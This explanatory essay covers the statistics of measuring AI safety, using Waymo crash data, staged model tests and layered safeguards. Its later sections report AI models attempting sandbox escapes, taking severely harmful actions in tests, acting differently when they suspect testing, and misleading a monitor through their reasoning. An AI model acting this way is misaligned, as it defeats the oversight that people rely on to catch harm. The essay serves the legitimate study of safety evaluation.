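Suppose a new rule takes effect and incidents fall from 50 a year to 40, with the same amount of use. The two counts would differ by chance even if the rule did nothing. If incidents happen independently, the standard deviation of the difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the two counts, here √90, or about 9.5. A fall of 10 is about one standard deviation, and chance alone produces a change that large quite often.

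A fall from 500 to 400 is also a 20% reduction, but the standard deviation of the difference is 30. The fall is more than three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual level of statistical significance, a regulator would need about 350 incidents in the year before the rule.

When incidents are as rare as Anthropic's break-ins, it would be hard to confirm that a safety measure worked even if it stopped them all. If a company had four incidents before adopting the measure and none during the same amount of use afterwards, the chance of all four falling in the earlier period by luck would be 1 in 16, or about 6%.

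A regulator could get larger numbers by pooling reports from every developer, but that wouldn't remove the distortion that better reporting causes, and it can make the distortion look statistically convincing. Suppose that after the rule takes effect, the true total falls from 500 incidents to 400, while the share that companies report rises from half to three quarters. The number of reports would rise from 250 to 300. That rise is about 2.1 standard deviations, so a statistician who didn't know that reporting had changed would conclude with some confidence that the rule had made things worse.

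One remedy is to count an outcome that is difficult to overlook, such as an airbag going off.

### Driverless cars

Researchers have measured the safety of driverless cars more thoroughly than that of any other AI system. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them to the public.

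Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since come close to the smaller figure. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo's published comparison, which combines deaths with serious injuries, implies 3 crashes causing either, where human drivers would have had about 58.

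*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises earlier comparisons. The latest peer-reviewed one seems to be a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its main results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a separate study that used insurance claims. The most independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

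| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same cities | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims against human drivers | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
| *Rise of the machines* | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same places and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
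| Waymo's own figures to June 2026 | 271.3 million | As in Kusano and colleagues, with Atlanta added | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The IIHS study counted 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The human figure comes from 900,509 crashes, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty is in Waymo's figure. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, but Collision Repair Mag reports that its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or fewer would have greatly changed the result.

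A perfect record can mislead in the same way. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, it had no such crashes in 67 million miles, which puts the upper limit on its crash rate at about 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it had none in 8.6 million miles, which puts the limit at about 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record is good news, but Waymo could have achieved it by luck while driving no better than people do.

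### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo's measured safety advantage depends on the human crash rate as well as its own. American police never hear about many minor accidents, but companies like Waymo have to report even small knocks. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

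The measured safety benefit can depend heavily on the choice of outcome and baseline. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a 35% lower crash rate in San Francisco, a much smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, the largest of any city. The two results needn't conflict, because Waymo counts injuries while the IIHS figure includes minor crashes. Waymo also weights its baseline towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

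Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. In the sample Jang used to compare severity, someone was hurt in 14% of crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They also add miles that only the taxi company needs. If a third of Waymo's miles were empty (an invented figure), its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.0 per million miles with a passenger, still some 73% below the human rate.

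The data also come mostly from the company's own reports. Jang used an AI model to classify the written descriptions of crashes that operators send to the federal government. When the operator had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, 46% of the descriptions mentioned neither the police nor anything else that would have made the crash reportable. Researchers who rely on the descriptions would therefore miss many reportable crashes. Only 7.5% of injury crashes had this problem, so researchers are less likely to miss those.

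Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. The insurance study partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were still 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims. A sober, careful driver might still do better than the average driver of those recent cars. The comparisons also leave out freeways.

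None of these objections seems large enough to remove the difference in injuries. Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on similar streets, although the size of the reduction is uncertain and there is little evidence on deaths alone. The conclusion doesn't extend to other companies' cars, as the results for Autoware.Universe show.

Comparing the safety of driverless cars with that of human drivers required a legal duty to report crashes, a company willing to publish its mileage, and decades of records on human drivers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses driverless cars to illustrate a properly framed question about AI harm: how many incidents with injury or property damage occur per million miles in a calendar year? For AI agents, the human baseline is often missing. For example, nobody seems to have counted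 how often human security testers attack the wrong company by mistake.

### Near misses and minor accidents

When catastrophes are too rare to count, researchers can count something more common that seems related to them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes are much more frequent than severe ones, so measuring them takes fewer miles. By then Waymo's cars had driven 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board, enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes.

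Minor crashes are a good substitute measure only if they rise and fall with severe ones. In an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers but 80% fewer injury crashes, so judging by police-reported crashes alone would have underestimated the benefit. For an AI agent, the error could go the other way. If a filter blocked clumsy attempts to break out of a sandbox but missed skilled ones, the near-miss figures would overstate how safe the agent was.

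The same indicator can also mean different things for human-driven and driverless cars. A human-driven car that needs towing after a crash has usually suffered real damage, but driverless taxi companies also tow cars that are barely damaged but can't resume driving by themselves. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Crashes while reversing made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones when any tow counted as a sign of severity, but none remained in the sample when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

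### Staged tests

Researchers can also create the dangerous situation on purpose. After the break-ins, Anthropic built simulations of several incidents and tested its models in them.

| Simulated test | What the test counted | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution | Runs with a severely harmful action | 82% | 27% | 33% |
| Programming and data tasks that the sandbox blocks | Runs with an attempt to get out | 59% | 70% | 0% |
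| Simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack | Runs with an attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A buyer comparing Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 would reach opposite conclusions from the first two rows, and the third wouldn't separate them. Models can fail the third test, since a version of another model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. By the rule of three, a score of 0% in 50 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

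Mythos 5's 82% in the staged test is about 19,000 times the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's first review. The test gave the model an impossible task while an automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. Staged tests are therefore useful for finding out what a model might do and for comparing versions under the same conditions, but multiplying their rates by the number of customers wouldn't give a meaningful forecast.

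When a model recognises a test, it is hard to predict whether the results will overstate or understate its safety. According to Upstox, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant with safety expectations when it suspected a test, which would make it look safer than it is. In the simulated hacking exercise, by contrast, models took severely harmful actions only after concluding, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Believing that nothing is real seems to make some models more reckless, so the test may make them look less safe than they are. Researchers can't correct for test awareness by adding a safety margin unless they know which effect is stronger.

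### Testing each safeguard separately

A developer might instead measure how often each safeguard fails and multiply the rates. Suppose an agent has to get past three safeguards to cause harm, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts, and the developer can establish this with a few thousand tests of each safeguard instead of 3 million tests of the whole system.

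The calculation is wrong if one cause can defeat all three controls. Suppose a shared cause, such as an administrator password that opens every barrier, defeats them all in 0.1% of attempts. The chance of total failure is then about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than calculated. Testing each control separately would hardly reveal the problem, because each would fail about 1.1% of the time instead of 1%.

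The monitor that missed Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident had a shared weakness of this kind, because the model's mistaken reasoning misled the monitor too. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers hid it. But always hiding the reasoning could make a monitor miss other harms. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had mentioned it.

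Failure rates also vary between incidents. Claude Code's automatic check would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, 55% in the one with Opus 4.7 and 7% in the one with the research model. An average of the three would overstate the check's protection against an attack like the last one.

### Why testing alone isn't enough

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether anyone could show that software was reliable enough for the most critical jobs, such as flying an airliner. A common target in aviation was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The rule of three implies that showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

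They also gave a less obvious argument, which starts from a tester who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. If the tester initially considers all failure rates equally likely, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system with a clean record of one year therefore has only an even chance of another clean year. The tester would need a clean record of 99 years to be 99% confident that the next year will be clean. These figures assume that neither the system nor its use changes, which is rarely true of AI models.

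Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good development practice, experience with earlier systems and the use of several independently written programs. They thought each could help, but that none could justify a figure as extreme as one in a billion. They advised against designs that depend on software being that reliable. For an AI agent, that would mean limiting what it can damage, so that nobody has to prove it will almost never fail.

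Knowing how a system is designed can still let engineers draw much stronger conclusions from a modest amount of testing. Suppose a review gives them good reason to be 90% sure that a test environment has no way out, and suppose any flaw they overlooked would let an agent out in one run in 1,000. After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that such a flaw exists falls from 10% to about 0.5%, and the chance of an escape in the next run is about 5 in a million. Without the review, 3,000 clean runs would support only an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the chance of an escape per run.

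Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and describes its crash data as "retrospective validation". It could hardly base that decision on crash data, because it can collect data on that scale only by putting the cars on public roads.

However, evidence about design and procedure should count only as far as it has been shown to be reliable. In the example, nearly all the benefit comes from the engineers' 90% confidence. A developer could check that figure by recording how often its past reviews turned out to be right. Before July 2026, Anthropic and its partner would probably have said they were more than 90% sure that their test machines had no internet access.
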